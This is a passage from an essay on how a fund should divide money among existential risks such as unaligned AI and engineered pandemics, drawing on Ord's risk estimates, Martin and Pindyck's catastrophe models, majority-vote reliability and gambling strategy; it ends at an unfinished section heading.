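The critics' best point is that extra money is more likely to achieve very little against unaligned AI than against biological risk. Scientists understand biological risk fairly well, and most of the remaining work is engineering, regulation and policy, whereas there is no agreed account of how unaligned AI would cause a catastrophe.

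*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that differences in tractability are usually limited. Suppose a typical problem has a 10 per cent chance of being solved with each doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10 per cent, and most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and people rarely find one that is still unsolved. Most problems therefore lie within a hundredfold range. If cause A is 300 times larger than cause B, A should still get three times as much money even if B is 100 times more tractable, which is the full width of that range.

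The post allows exceptions, including problems that nobody has a plan for attacking, such as teleportation. A commenter points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, had said it saw no promising way to attack the core problem in its field.

A hundredfold range in tractability is smaller than a 300-fold difference in size, but much larger than the differences in size among the largest existential risks. Ord estimates the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If the two are equally tractable, dividing $1 billion in proportion to their odds gives AI $763 million and pandemics $237 million. Now suppose, using invented figures, that doubling spending would remove 2 per cent of the AI risk but 10 per cent of the pandemic risk. Multiplying each risk's odds by its tractability gives AI $392 million and pandemics $608 million.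 Pandemics get more whenever they are more than about 3.2 times as tractable as AI, so a fund would need only modest evidence about tractability to give pandemics the larger share.

### When half the money achieves nothing

Expected returns to funding can look smooth when we don't know where a threshold lies, but the threshold reappears once we know more about the problem. When Covid appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it, so by the logarithmic rule the first few million dollars should have been the most valuable. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that they weren't, because a few million dollars would never pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Going from $1 million to $2 million therefore could not give an appreciable chance of success, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion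 could. The commenter calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning an assumption that people should use only while they know nothing about a problem's structure.

If projects are known to need a minimum amount of funding before they do any good, splitting money between them can waste all of it. A fund that split $1 billion evenly between two $600 million vaccine plants would finish neither. It should build one and spend the remaining $400 million on work that has no such minimum. If the cheapest useful plant cost $3 billion, the fund should build none unless other donors would pay the rest.

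Sometimes people know only part of how difficult a task is. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a task has a repetitive part known to take 1,000 units and another part of unknown difficulty. The first 1,000 units cannot finish the task, and returns may become roughly logarithmic only some way beyond that. In the opposite case, people know a slow method that would certainly work with 100,000 units and are looking for a shortcut. Expected returns are then roughly logarithmic up to about 100,000 units, where the chance of success jumps.

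Very neglected fields can also have nothing for donors to fund. Another commenter on the tractability post looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause and dropped it after finding no organisations working on it. A donor could set one up, but the first few grants would pay for very little adaptation.

Defenders of the soundness condition can best argue for concentration by pointing to thresholds, since a half-finished programme against the main risk may be worthless. But thresholds apply to small risks too. If $500 million would complete an asteroid defence and the pandemic programme would cost far more than anyone will pay, the fund should finish the asteroid defence, however large the pandemic risk is.

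### The world's budget and one donor's

Ord's rule applies to the world's whole budget. He advises individual donors and groups instead to use their money to bring the world's portfolio closer to the ideal. Suppose the ideal shares for AI and pandemics are 3 to 1, and the world now spends $250 million on AI and $150 million on pandemics. A donor with $10 million should give it all to AI rather than divide it 3 to 1, and everyone else's new money should also go to AI until it has received another $200 million in total. If the world were spending $350 million on AI and $50 million on pandemics, the same donor with the same beliefs should give everything to pandemics.

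This works less well when donors disagree. Imagine two donors with $100 million each, one of whom thinks that AI should get everything, while the other thinks that AI and pandemics should get equal amounts. If each divides their own money according to their own view, AI gets $150 million and pandemics get $50 million. But if the second donor gives last, they could follow Ord's advice and give the whole $100 million to pandemics. The total would then be split equally, and the first donor's opinion would have had no effect. This gives whoever donates last an advantage, whether or not they are right. If the two donors are equally likely to be right, the three-to-one split looks fairer and probably wiser.

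### Should a small donor pick one cause?

The economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Giving your all* (1997) that a small donor who cares only about the recipients should give everything to a single charity. If someone gives their first $100 to CARE, an aid charity, they have judged it the best use of the money. The problem is so large that $100 barely changes it, so CARE should still be the best use of the next $100. Giving that to the American Cancer Society would mean admitting that the first gift was a mistake. Landsburg asks such a donor to imagine that a stranger has also given $100 to CARE today. Few people would switch to cancer because of the stranger's gift, and he sees no more reason to switch because of their own. He suspects that people who split their donations like being able to say they gave to both.

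*The one charity theorem* puts this more generally. Let the total good done, u, depend smoothly on the sums x₁, x₂ and so on that the donor gives to each charity. For small gifts,

u ≈ u(0) + x₁ × (gain per dollar at charity 1) + x₂ × (gain per dollar at charity 2) + …

If each charity's gain per dollar is fixed, the total gain is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the highest gain per dollar. This is a good approximation when the gift is small relative to a field's funding. With logarithmic returns, giving $1,000 to a field that already receives $100 million lowers the value of the next dollar there by about 0.001 per cent, so splitting the gift makes sense only if the runner-up is almost exactly as good. A gift of $100 million would halve the value of the next dollar, so the runner-up may well deserve some of the money.

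The theorem can fail in two cases, when the donor is large compared with the charity and when the charity has a threshold in a known place. It still holds if the threshold's place is unknown. For example, a Kickstarter project gets its money only if pledges reach a target, but for a donor who can't predict other people's pledges, the expected result still changes smoothly with the amount given.

Small charities are more common in work on existential risk than in aid. In the last quarter of 2022, the median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects to reduce such risks, was about $8,200. A donor with $10,000 could have paid for a whole typical grant, and more money to the same person might have done much less. This is a reason to support several projects, but not yet several causes, because the field as a whole is still far larger than the donor's contribution.

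The expected gain per dollar already accounts for uncertainty about which cause is best, which many people raise as a reason to spread their giving. *Philanthropic diversification*, an EA Forum encyclopaedia entry, notes that giving to several charities lowers the chance of having no impact, and that even donors who don't mind risk in principle can lose heart when their gifts turn out to have done little. It adds that active donors may learn more about each charity they support, and that new evidence can change their minds. The last point justifies giving to different causes in different years, but not splitting this year's gift. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. He accepts some reasons for supporting several charities, but thinks the most persuasive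 ones apply to large grant-making institutions and not to typical individual donors.

*Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* recommends a compromise in which a donor considers several models of the world and gives to each option in proportion to its chance of being best. The post raises the concern that this may be "risk aversion introduced through the backdoor", and one of its examples supports that concern. Two options have expected values of 15 and 15 + x, and for x below 10 the method splits the money evenly, for an expected value of 15 + x/2. When x is 9, the split yields 19.5, while giving everything to the better option would yield 24.

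For a large budget, though, nearly the same rule can be exactly right. If only one of several programmes will matter, programme *i* has probability qᵢ of being the one, and the returns to each are logarithmic, then the expected benefit is proportional to the sum of qᵢ × log(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the amount spent on programme *i*. This sum is largest when each programme receives a share qᵢ of the budget. This is Ord's principle with the chance of mattering in place of the size of the risk. Uncertainty is a reason to spread the budget here because returns diminish, which they don't for a small donor.

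The EA Forum entry points out that small donors may together push the best charity well into diminishing returns if they all give to it at the same moment. They can avoid this by coordinating, either by pooling their money or by publishing their plans, and each can still give to one cause. A commenter on Malde's *Against philanthropic diversification* (2022) makes a better case for splitting gifts, based on how it helps charities. A charity with 100 donors who each give $1,000 is less beholden to any of them than a charity with one donor who gives $100,000, and it can show larger funders that many people think its work is worth supporting.

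### AI safety as an investment portfolio

The same dispute has taken place over how to divide researchers among approaches to AI safety. One side drew on finance to argue that if a field puts all its resources into the approach with the highest expected value, the whole field fails if that approach fails. A researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, called this analogy mistaken because, as with the fund, what matters is the probability of catastrophe, not the variance.

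The researcher would look instead at where each person has a comparative advantage and at how returns change as a field grows. Research is very hard to do alone, so the first few people to join a field probably make each other more productive, and diminishing returns set in later. Alignment work might also reduce the risk only once it is fully mature. In that case, the researcher thought, all the alignment work should focus on the path most likely to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The researcher still favoured a diverse portfolio, because trying several approaches helps the field learn which ones work.

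That last point probably matters more than the rest, and the field also gains from spreading effort across methods. But neither side of this exchange addresses how to divide effort between AI and pandemics.

### How far people agree on the ranking

To apply the proportionality principle, a fund needs probability estimates for each risk, and most people start from those Ord published in 2020. The table gives his estimates for the next hundred years and shows how a billion dollars would be divided if the risks were equally tractable and returns were logarithmic.

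| Danger | Ord's estimate | Share by probability | Share by odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | $527m | $545m |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | $176m | $169m |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | $176m | $169m |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 | $105m | $100m |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | $5m | $5m |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | $5m | $5m |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | $5m | $5m |
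| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | $0.5m | $0.5m |

80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* reports that Ord puts the total risk at 1 in 6. With his figures, the last two columns are so similar that the argument over probabilities and odds hardly matters.

More than a quarter of the money would go to unforeseen dangers and to a mixed group that includes lasting dystopia, nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets. Nobody can run a programme against a specific danger they haven't foreseen. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that research on priorities and better decision-making in institutions would be among the best ways to address both groups, since they would help people notice and handle many risks. Taken literally,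 Ord's table therefore supports a large budget for the general safety of the core asset.

The same post questions several of the entries. Its author was surprised that other environmental damage was rated as dangerous as nuclear war and ten times as dangerous as natural pandemics, and doubts that anyone can know such numbers to within a factor of three. Ord's discussion of unaligned AI is mostly about a system that seizes control. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, but it is unclear whether his estimate includes them. An informal survey from 2008 was somewhat more pessimistic overall and in roughly the same range for AI and engineered pandemics. However, it asked about extinction before 2100, and later estimates may be partly copied from earlier ones.

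People who work on AI often give higher figures. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, many alignment researchers put the existential risk from transformative AI at around 30 per cent, three times Ord's estimate. Others think the prominent estimates are far too high. In June 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the possibility in its title that the top ones were 50,000 times too high, and analysed them with a model of the optimizer's curse, which is that the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too large. This should worry a fund that concentrates on the largest risk, particularly since the estimate for AI rests on far less evidence than the one for asteroids, where astronomers have data and established models.

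Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics give a ratio of 3 to 1, and actual spending has been closer to that than one might expect. According to the labels in its grants database, Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker in the effective altruism community, gave 18.4 per cent of its 2024 grants to risks from advanced AI and 4.0 per cent to biosecurity and pandemics, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. Averaged over 2022 to 2024, the ratio of AI grants to grants against other extinction risks was nearer 2 to 1. The comparison is rough, because another 15.7 per cent of the 2024 grants went to building up the field in general, perhaps half of it for AI. It also covers only one funder, while Ord's principle applies to everyone's spending, including what governments spend on disease control.

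Under logarithmic returns, errors in the risk estimates do fairly little harm. If the AI risk is really 30 per cent and the other entries are right, AI should get 77 per cent of the budget, rather than the 53 per cent implied by Ord's figures. If it is 1 in 30, AI should get 27 per cent. In either case, following Ord's figures would do only as much harm as losing 12 or 13 per cent of the money and dividing the rest perfectly. The harm is small because a risk that gets too little still gets the most productive part of its budget. A donor who puts everything into one cause lacks this protection and depends on others to fund the rest.

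## Choose which catastrophes to avert when each remedy is costly

A fund with a billion dollars only has to divide a fixed budget. A government can raise taxes to pay for more protection, but those taxes do serious harm if protection costs a sizeable share of everything people consume. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that the usual economic advice to avert every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost can fail, even when the catastrophes are independent of one another.

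In the model, consumption per person grows steadily until a catastrophe permanently lowers it by some fraction. Each type of catastrophe occurs at random, at a known average rate, and can recur. Society can rule out any one type by paying a permanent tax of a fixed share of consumption. The benefit is society's willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that people could give up forever for the protection without being worse off than if they had done nothing.

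The model also includes risk aversion, η, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the consumption, and if η is 3, eight times as much. Economists who study financial markets and the wider economy usually put η between 2 and 5. The utility of consuming C is C^(1−η)/(1−η), which is negative when η is above 1, so a welfare figure closer to zero is better.

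### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Suppose consumption today is 1, and two catastrophes are certain to strike later unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, so if society does nothing, later consumption will be 1/4. With η at 2 and no discounting, welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption in the two periods, or −(1 + 4) = −5.

People would give up to 40 per cent of their consumption in both periods to avert one of the catastrophes. That would leave them with 0.6 today and 0.3 later, and welfare would again be −5. If each remedy costs 35 per cent of consumption, each catastrophe passes the usual test, but society does best by averting exactly one.

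| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting either catastrophe is worth 40 per cent of people's consumption only while the other is still coming, because that background risk would leave them poor, and a further loss would then hurt them badly. Once society has averted one, people can expect to be better off, so averting the other is worth only 33 per cent of their consumption, less than it costs.

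Martin and Pindyck point out that giving up 40 per cent of consumption to avert the first catastrophe makes any further sacrifice more painful. It also makes the second catastrophe more painful, in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. The second remedy therefore does not fail because the first has used up the money. Even if averting the first catastrophe cost nothing, averting the second would still be worth only 33 per cent of consumption.

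For catastrophes like these, the reverse of the soundness condition holds. Dealing with one danger makes work on the others less valuable, whereas with existential risks in series it makes that work more valuable.

### Benefits add, costs multiply

In the full model, with catastrophes arriving at random, let w be the willingness to pay to avert a catastrophe and τ the tax that would do it. Martin and Pindyck convert both into units of utility:

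B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

When η is 2, these are simply w/(1 − w) and τ/(1 − τ). Society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest score, where

score = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

and doing nothing scores 1. The benefits add because each type of catastrophe contributes its own amount to the expected damage, much as hazards add, so averting two types removes the sum of their contributions. The costs multiply because a second tax takes its share of what the first has left.

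Suppose society has decided to avert the first catastrophe. Averting the second as well raises the score only if

B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁

The ordinary test would require only that B₂/K₂ exceed 1. Here the threshold rises with the value of the first remedy but doesn't depend on that remedy's cost, K₁.

The hurdle can be very high. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, η is 3 and averting the first catastrophe is worth 60 per cent of consumption. Averting the second is worth 20 per cent on its own and costs 10 per cent, but B₂/K₂ is about 2.4, well below the hurdle of 6.25. Once society has averted the first catastrophe, averting the second is worth only about 4 per cent, which is less than it costs.

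The ordinary rule applies again when η is 1, or logarithmic utility. Halving consumption then does the same harm to rich and poor, so averting one catastrophe doesn't affect the value of averting another. In the two-period example, averting each would be worth about 29 per cent of consumption whatever society did about the other. Society should therefore avert neither if each costs 35 per cent to avert, and both if each costs 25 per cent. The ordinary rule is also nearly right for projects that are small in total compared with the economy, but many small projects can add up. If society faces a great many independent catastrophes, each worth 2 per cent of consumption to avert and costing 1.5 per cent, it should avert 17 of them when η is 2 and only 6 when η is 4.

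The result also depends on whether the remedies change the level of consumption or its growth rate. A referee pointed out that the ordinary rule holds if both benefits and costs change the growth rate. Martin and Pindyck consider that assumption much less reasonable for costs, and I think they are right about a tax that pays for container inspections or vaccine factories. A remedy that held back new technology might be different, since its main cost could well be slower growth.

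### Dealing with the worst one first

Martin and Pindyck test a natural rule, which is to avert the worst catastrophe and then decide about the rest, on an example with three catastrophes and η = 2. Averting the first is worth half of all consumption and costs a third, so B = 1 and K = 0.5. Averting either of the others is worth 37.5 per cent and costs 20 per cent, so B = 0.6 and K = 0.25 for each.

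| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Second only | 1.6 / 1.25 | 1.28 |
| First and second | 2.6 / 1.875 | 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 / 2.34 | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 2.2 / 1.56 | 1.41 |

When η is 2, a score of 1.41 means society is as well off as if it did nothing and had 41 per cent more consumption for ever.

A government that starts by averting the worst catastrophe gets a score of 1.33. Averting the second as well raises the score to 1.39, but adding the third would lower it to 1.37, so the government stops at two. It could reach 1.41 by averting only the second and third. Their remedies together cost 36 per cent of consumption, only slightly more than the 33 per cent for the first, and bring a larger benefit. The government misses this option because it compares one remedy at a time and doesn't give up the one it chose first.

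Choosing the best ratio of benefit to cost would have worked here, as the ratio is 2.4 for the smaller catastrophes and 2 for the large one. It can fail elsewhere, though. Martin and Pindyck give a case in which one catastrophe has B = 8 and K = 0.4 and another has B = 36 and K = 4. The first has by far the better ratio, 20 against 9, but averting it scores 6.4, while averting only the second scores 7.4. (With η at 2, the second remedy would take 80 per cent of consumption, so this is hardly a practical case.)

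These failures come largely from treating each remedy as all or nothing. Martin and Pindyck also consider partial remedies, priced so that removing half of a risk and then the other half costs the same as removing it all at once. Society should then rank the catastrophes by value for money, B/log(1 + K), rather than by size, and work down the list until the ratio no longer exceeds the hurdle. In general, at most one catastrophe gets a partial remedy. In the three-catastrophe example, society would avert the second and third completely and cut the rate of the first by about 27 per cent, for a score of 1.42.

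No simple rule always finds the best set of all-or-nothing remedies. A remedy that is both the most valuable and the cheapest always belongs in the set, and one that costs more than it is worth never does. Otherwise, the choice can change in odd ways with risk aversion (η). Martin and Pindyck drew costs and benefits at random for eight catastrophes. In this example, society should avert only a single "doomsday" catastrophe when η is 5, but two others instead when η is 4. The safe method is to score every possible combination, which agrees with Elga's advice to compare complete budgets. A computer can do this easily, since seven catastrophes give only 128 combinations.

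### Seven catastrophes with rough numbers

Martin and Pindyck then applied the rule to seven real dangers, assuming 2 per cent growth and discounting future utility at 2 per cent a year. In the table, "worth" is the willingness to pay to avert each catastrophe while all the others remain.

| Catastrophe | Average interval | Average loss of consumption | Cost | Worth at η = 2 | Worth at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
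| Mega-virus | 50 years | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, accept | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, accept |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, accept |
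| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, accept | 2.0%, accept |

Averting any one of the seven catastrophes is worth more than it costs, but society should avert only five when η, the measure of risk aversion, is 2, and only four when it is 4. With η at 4, the values of averting each catastrophe separately add up to about 91 per cent of consumption, while averting all seven together is worth 44 per cent. Climate catastrophe joins the list of those to avert when risk aversion is higher because it is rare but severe, and risk-averse people care most about severe losses.

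The inputs are weak, as the paper acknowledges. The rate for nuclear terrorism is an average of two estimates, one of which is 14 times the other. The cost of stopping a mega-virus is a "best guess", made without any known published figure. The model holds the rate of climate catastrophes constant, although it is more likely to rise. The conclusion about climate in particular shouldn't carry much weight.

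On these numbers, a government would lose little by ignoring the theory and averting all seven catastrophes. With η at 2, this would cost it the equivalent of about 1 per cent of consumption compared with averting the best five, and with η at 4 about 2 per cent. Stopping after the mega-virus would cost much more, about 9 per cent when η is 2. Repeatedly adding whichever remedy raised the score most would produce the right list for both values of η. That procedure fails in the three-catastrophe example because the remedies there cost a fifth or a third of consumption, while none here costs more than 4 per cent.

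The model also gives a reason to favour measures that work against several dangers. Averting nuclear terrorism and averting bioterrorism each cost 3 per cent, and both remedies include better surveillance and intelligence. If one programme costing 3 per cent could avert both, society would get the sum of the benefits while paying the tax only once. With η at 2 and no other remedies, the score would rise from 1.08 to 1.11. General work on the safety of the core asset has this advantage whenever it actually reduces several risks.

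### Catastrophes that kill

A mega-virus mostly kills people rather than making them poorer. In the 2015 application, Martin and Pindyck translated a death rate of 3.5 per cent into a 17.5 per cent loss of consumption. In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, Pindyck and Martin (2017) put deaths into the model directly, using the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. If people will pay $1,000 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Estimates range from 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, and Pindyck and Martin use 7. With η at 2, a death is as bad as an 88 per cent fall in that person's consumption, and killing 5 per cent of the population is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 26 per cent.

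They compare a mega-virus that kills about 5 per cent of people with nuclear terrorism, which they treat as causing only a loss of consumption. Each costs 5 per cent to avert. With η at 2, welfare is −77.8 if society does nothing, −69.4 if it averts only the terrorism, −60.2 if it averts only the virus and −55.4 if it averts both. With η at 4, averting both is only slightly better than averting the virus alone, at −7.55 against −7.56. If a life is worth 3 times lifetime consumption instead of 7, society should avert only the terrorism. If the population isn't growing, it should avert only the virus.

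Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extended the same model, replacing terrorism with severe recessions. They estimate that averting pandemics like the Spanish flu of 1918–19 is worth about 10 per cent of consumption if such pandemics come every 50 years on average, and 18 per cent if they come every 25. More than a third of this value comes from the background risk of recessions. Averting both pandemics and recessions is again worth less than the sum of the separate values, so the choices still depend on each other. But the rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds, because a deadly catastrophe divides the population into the living and the dead, so society has to calculate its welfare under each combination directly.

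### When the catastrophe is extinction

None of this covers extinction. Martin and Pindyck left nuclear war and asteroids out of the 2015 application, and their formula could not have handled a danger that ends consumption. When η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If two dangers could each bring consumption to zero, welfare is minus infinity as long as either remains, so averting just one achieves nothing by this measure. Martin and Pindyck avoid the problem by assuming that extreme losses are sufficiently unlikely.

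The later model treats each death as a finite loss, but it doesn't extend naturally to human extinction. It assigns the dead some utility because they can leave their wealth to others, which is impossible after extinction. The value of a statistical life also comes from choices about small risks. Multiplying it by the population of the United States gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the $800 trillion present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck conclude that adding up individual values in this way overstates what society would pay. They also take no position on how much the existence of future people is worth, which matters a great deal when the risk is extinction.

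Suppose the catastrophes in the two-period example would wipe out humanity instead of halving consumption. Two independent dangers each have a 50 per cent chance of doing this before the second period. A period of human life at today's standard has a value of 1, and a period without people has a value of 0. Averting either danger would reduce the value of life in both periods by a fifth.

If society does nothing, the expected value is 1 + 0.25, or 1.25. Averting one danger gives 0.8 × (1 + 0.5), or 1.20, and averting both gives 0.64 × 2, or 1.28. So buying one remedy is worse than doing nothing, but buying both is better. Judging each remedy separately therefore leads society to buy too few, whereas it led society to buy too many when the catastrophes halved consumption.

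The difference arises because escaping one halving of consumption makes the next halving less harmful to a person, whereas escaping one extinction gives them more to lose from the next. Martin and Pindyck's higher hurdle for the second project therefore shouldn't be applied to existential risks in series. Their warning against comparing remedies one at a time still applies, although it matters little when every risk is small.

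## Test whether several weak methods add up to a strong one

A fund that has chosen a danger to work on must decide whether to improve its best method or pay for others as well. Suppose the danger is an engineered pandemic, and that laboratory safety rules, early detection and fast vaccines each have an independent 40 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. If one success is enough, the protections work in parallel, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent.

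To do as well with its best method alone, the fund would have to nearly double that method's success rate. A smaller improvement can add less than a weak second method would. Raising the first method's success rate from 40 to 50 per cent adds 10 points to the overall chance of success. Adding an independent method that works one time in six does the same, because it succeeds in a sixth of the 60 per cent of cases in which the first fails. Any independent method with better odds than that adds more than the improvement for the same money. Even one that works 5 per cent of the time adds 3 points.

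The answer changes if at least two methods must work. Suppose the fund pays for three systems that each detect 40 per cent of outbreaks, and the government acts only when at least two raise the alarm. The chance that it acts on a given outbreak is 35 per cent, which is lower than the 40 per cent chance if it relied on a single system. If each system detects 90 per cent of outbreaks, the chance is 97 per cent.

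| Chance that each of three methods works | One is enough | Two must work | All three must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78% | 35% | 6% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

A government might still wait for two alarms because some alarms are false. If each of three systems independently raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet years, acting on any single alarm would cause a needless emergency in 27 per cent of those years. Waiting for a second alarm would reduce that to under 3 per cent. The same trade-off appears in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which combined several ways of using an AI model to identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. Accepting a label from either of two methods found the most members of the public (85 per cent), while requiring two methods to agree gave the most reliable labels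 (93 per cent correct). A majority vote of three methods gave the best balance between finding members of the public and labelling them correctly.

### Where the one-half threshold comes from

Going from one component to a majority of three changes the result only when the two new components agree with each other and disagree with the first. Let each component work with probability *p*. The newcomers rescue a failed first component with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*², and they overrule a working one with probability *p* × (1 − *p*)². The gain from adding them is the difference,

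*p* × (1 − *p*) × (2*p* − 1)

which is positive only if *p* is above one-half. At 90 per cent the gain is 7.2 points, and at 40 per cent it is a loss of 4.8. Larger numbers exaggerate both effects. With 101 components, a majority works about 98 per cent of the time if each works 60 per cent of the time, and about 2 per cent of the time if each works 40 per cent.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem of this kind about voters in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that voters choose between two answers, that they are right or wrong independently of each other, and that each has the same chance *p*, above one-half, of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty, even if *p* is only slightly above one-half, because the share of correct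 votes in a very large group settles close to *p*.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann applied the same arithmetic to machines. He proposed feeding the same information into three identical machines and passing their outputs to a "majority organ", which adopts whichever answer at least two of them give. The improvement is greatest when each machine is wrong 21.2 per cent of the time and the majority 11.6 per cent.

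But the majority organ can fail too. If it errs with probability ε and each machine with probability η, the final answer is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

Suppose the organ errs 10 per cent of the time. Three machines that are each wrong 30 per cent of the time then give a wrong answer 27 per cent of the time, a slight improvement on one machine. Three machines that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time give a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time, so one machine alone would be better. Von Neumann showed that if the organ errs at least one time in six, tripling the machines never helps, however good they are.

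*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) gives a short proof of this limit and extends it to larger majorities. The organ's error rate must be below about 23 per cent for five machines and 30 per cent for nine, and the limit approaches one-half as the number of machines grows. In the outbreak systems, the organ is the official who reads the alarms. If the official decides wrongly one time in six, three detectors and the official do no better than one detector that triggers the response automatically.

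Making a whole machine reliable this way is even harder. Von Neumann's first construction requires organs with an error rate below 0.73 per cent. The number of organs also roughly triples with every step in the longest chain of operations, so a ten-step chain requires about 59,000. He called this impractical and turned to a design that carries each message on a large bundle of lines.

### A gambler who needs to double their money

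Suppose a gambler has $1,000, needs $2,000, and has a 45 per cent chance of winning each bet at even money. Betting everything at once succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Betting $100 at a time, until the gambler has either $2,000 or nothing, succeeds only about 12 per cent of the time. If the chance of winning each bet is 55 per cent, small bets raise the chance of success from 55 to 88 per cent.

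To see why, take any sequence of $100 bets that ends at $2,000. It contains ten more wins than losses. Turning every win into a loss and every loss into a win gives a sequence that ends at zero, with ten more losses than wins. If *p* is the chance of winning a bet, the successful sequence is [*p*/(1 − *p*)]¹⁰ times as probable as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so when the gambler divides the money into *n* equal stakes,

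odds of success = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ

| Number of stakes | Success at 45% per bet | Success at 55% per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 12% | 88% |
| 20 | 2% | 98% |

With a 45 per cent chance of winning, each bet loses a tenth of the stake on average. The gambler who bets $100 at a time makes about 76 bets on average, staking about $7,600 in total, and so loses about $760 on average, while the gambler who bets everything at once stakes only $1,000 and loses $100 on average.

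*Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) recounts Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's proof that when the chance of winning is below one-half, no strategy beats "bold play", which means always betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Sheldon Ross later showed that when the chance is above one-half and bets must be whole numbers, the best strategy is to bet the minimum every time.

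Bold play is not always best. Dubins found that it can fail if the chance of winning varies with the gambler's fortune, even when that chance stays below one-half. Schweinsberg proved that it also fails for some starting fortunes when the casino caps bets at an irrational fraction of the target. A gambler who bets slightly less than the maximum and loses can have just enough money left to reach the target in fewer wins. Bold play is still best if the cap is exactly a third, a quarter or any other unit fraction of the target.

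The soundness condition is literally true here. A position is sound if each bet has a better than even chance of winning, a definition that doesn't depend on the result. Spreading the money over many bets helps when the odds are better than even and hurts when they are worse.

### How far civilisation resembles the gambler

Small bets help a gambler with a 55 per cent chance of winning each one only because no single loss bankrupts him. He can lose $100 and carry on with $900. Extinction is as final as bankruptcy, and humanity has to survive every danger that puts everything at stake. Even with a 55 per cent chance of surviving each, it would survive ten independent dangers only about 0.25 per cent of the time.

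The gambler also has to bet, because staying at $1,000 counts as failure. A civilisation can usually refuse a gamble that is more likely to harm it than to help. If a government expects each stage of introducing a new technology to do more harm than good, bold play would mean introducing it all at once, but the government would do much better to stop if it can. The comparison works better for someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly perish if it stays as it is, because a single risky attempt at safety might then be the best option left.

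The gambler's odds are also fixed, but a civilisation can spend money to improve its own. Raising the chance of winning each bet from 45 to 55 per cent adds 10 percentage points to the overall chance of success for someone who bets everything at once, and 76 points for someone who makes ten-per-cent bets. This is a strong argument for strengthening the core before spreading out, if spreading out means taking many steps that could each leave humanity slightly better or worse off. Policies that a government can try on a small scale and reverse might be steps of this kind.

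The one-half threshold doesn't apply to most methods against a single danger. A failed vaccine programme wastes money, but it doesn't normally stop effective laboratory rules from working. A method with a 10 per cent chance of working is therefore worth considering. The threshold matters when methods can overrule one another, as competing warnings can, or when their failures do real damage.

### When the methods fail for the same reason

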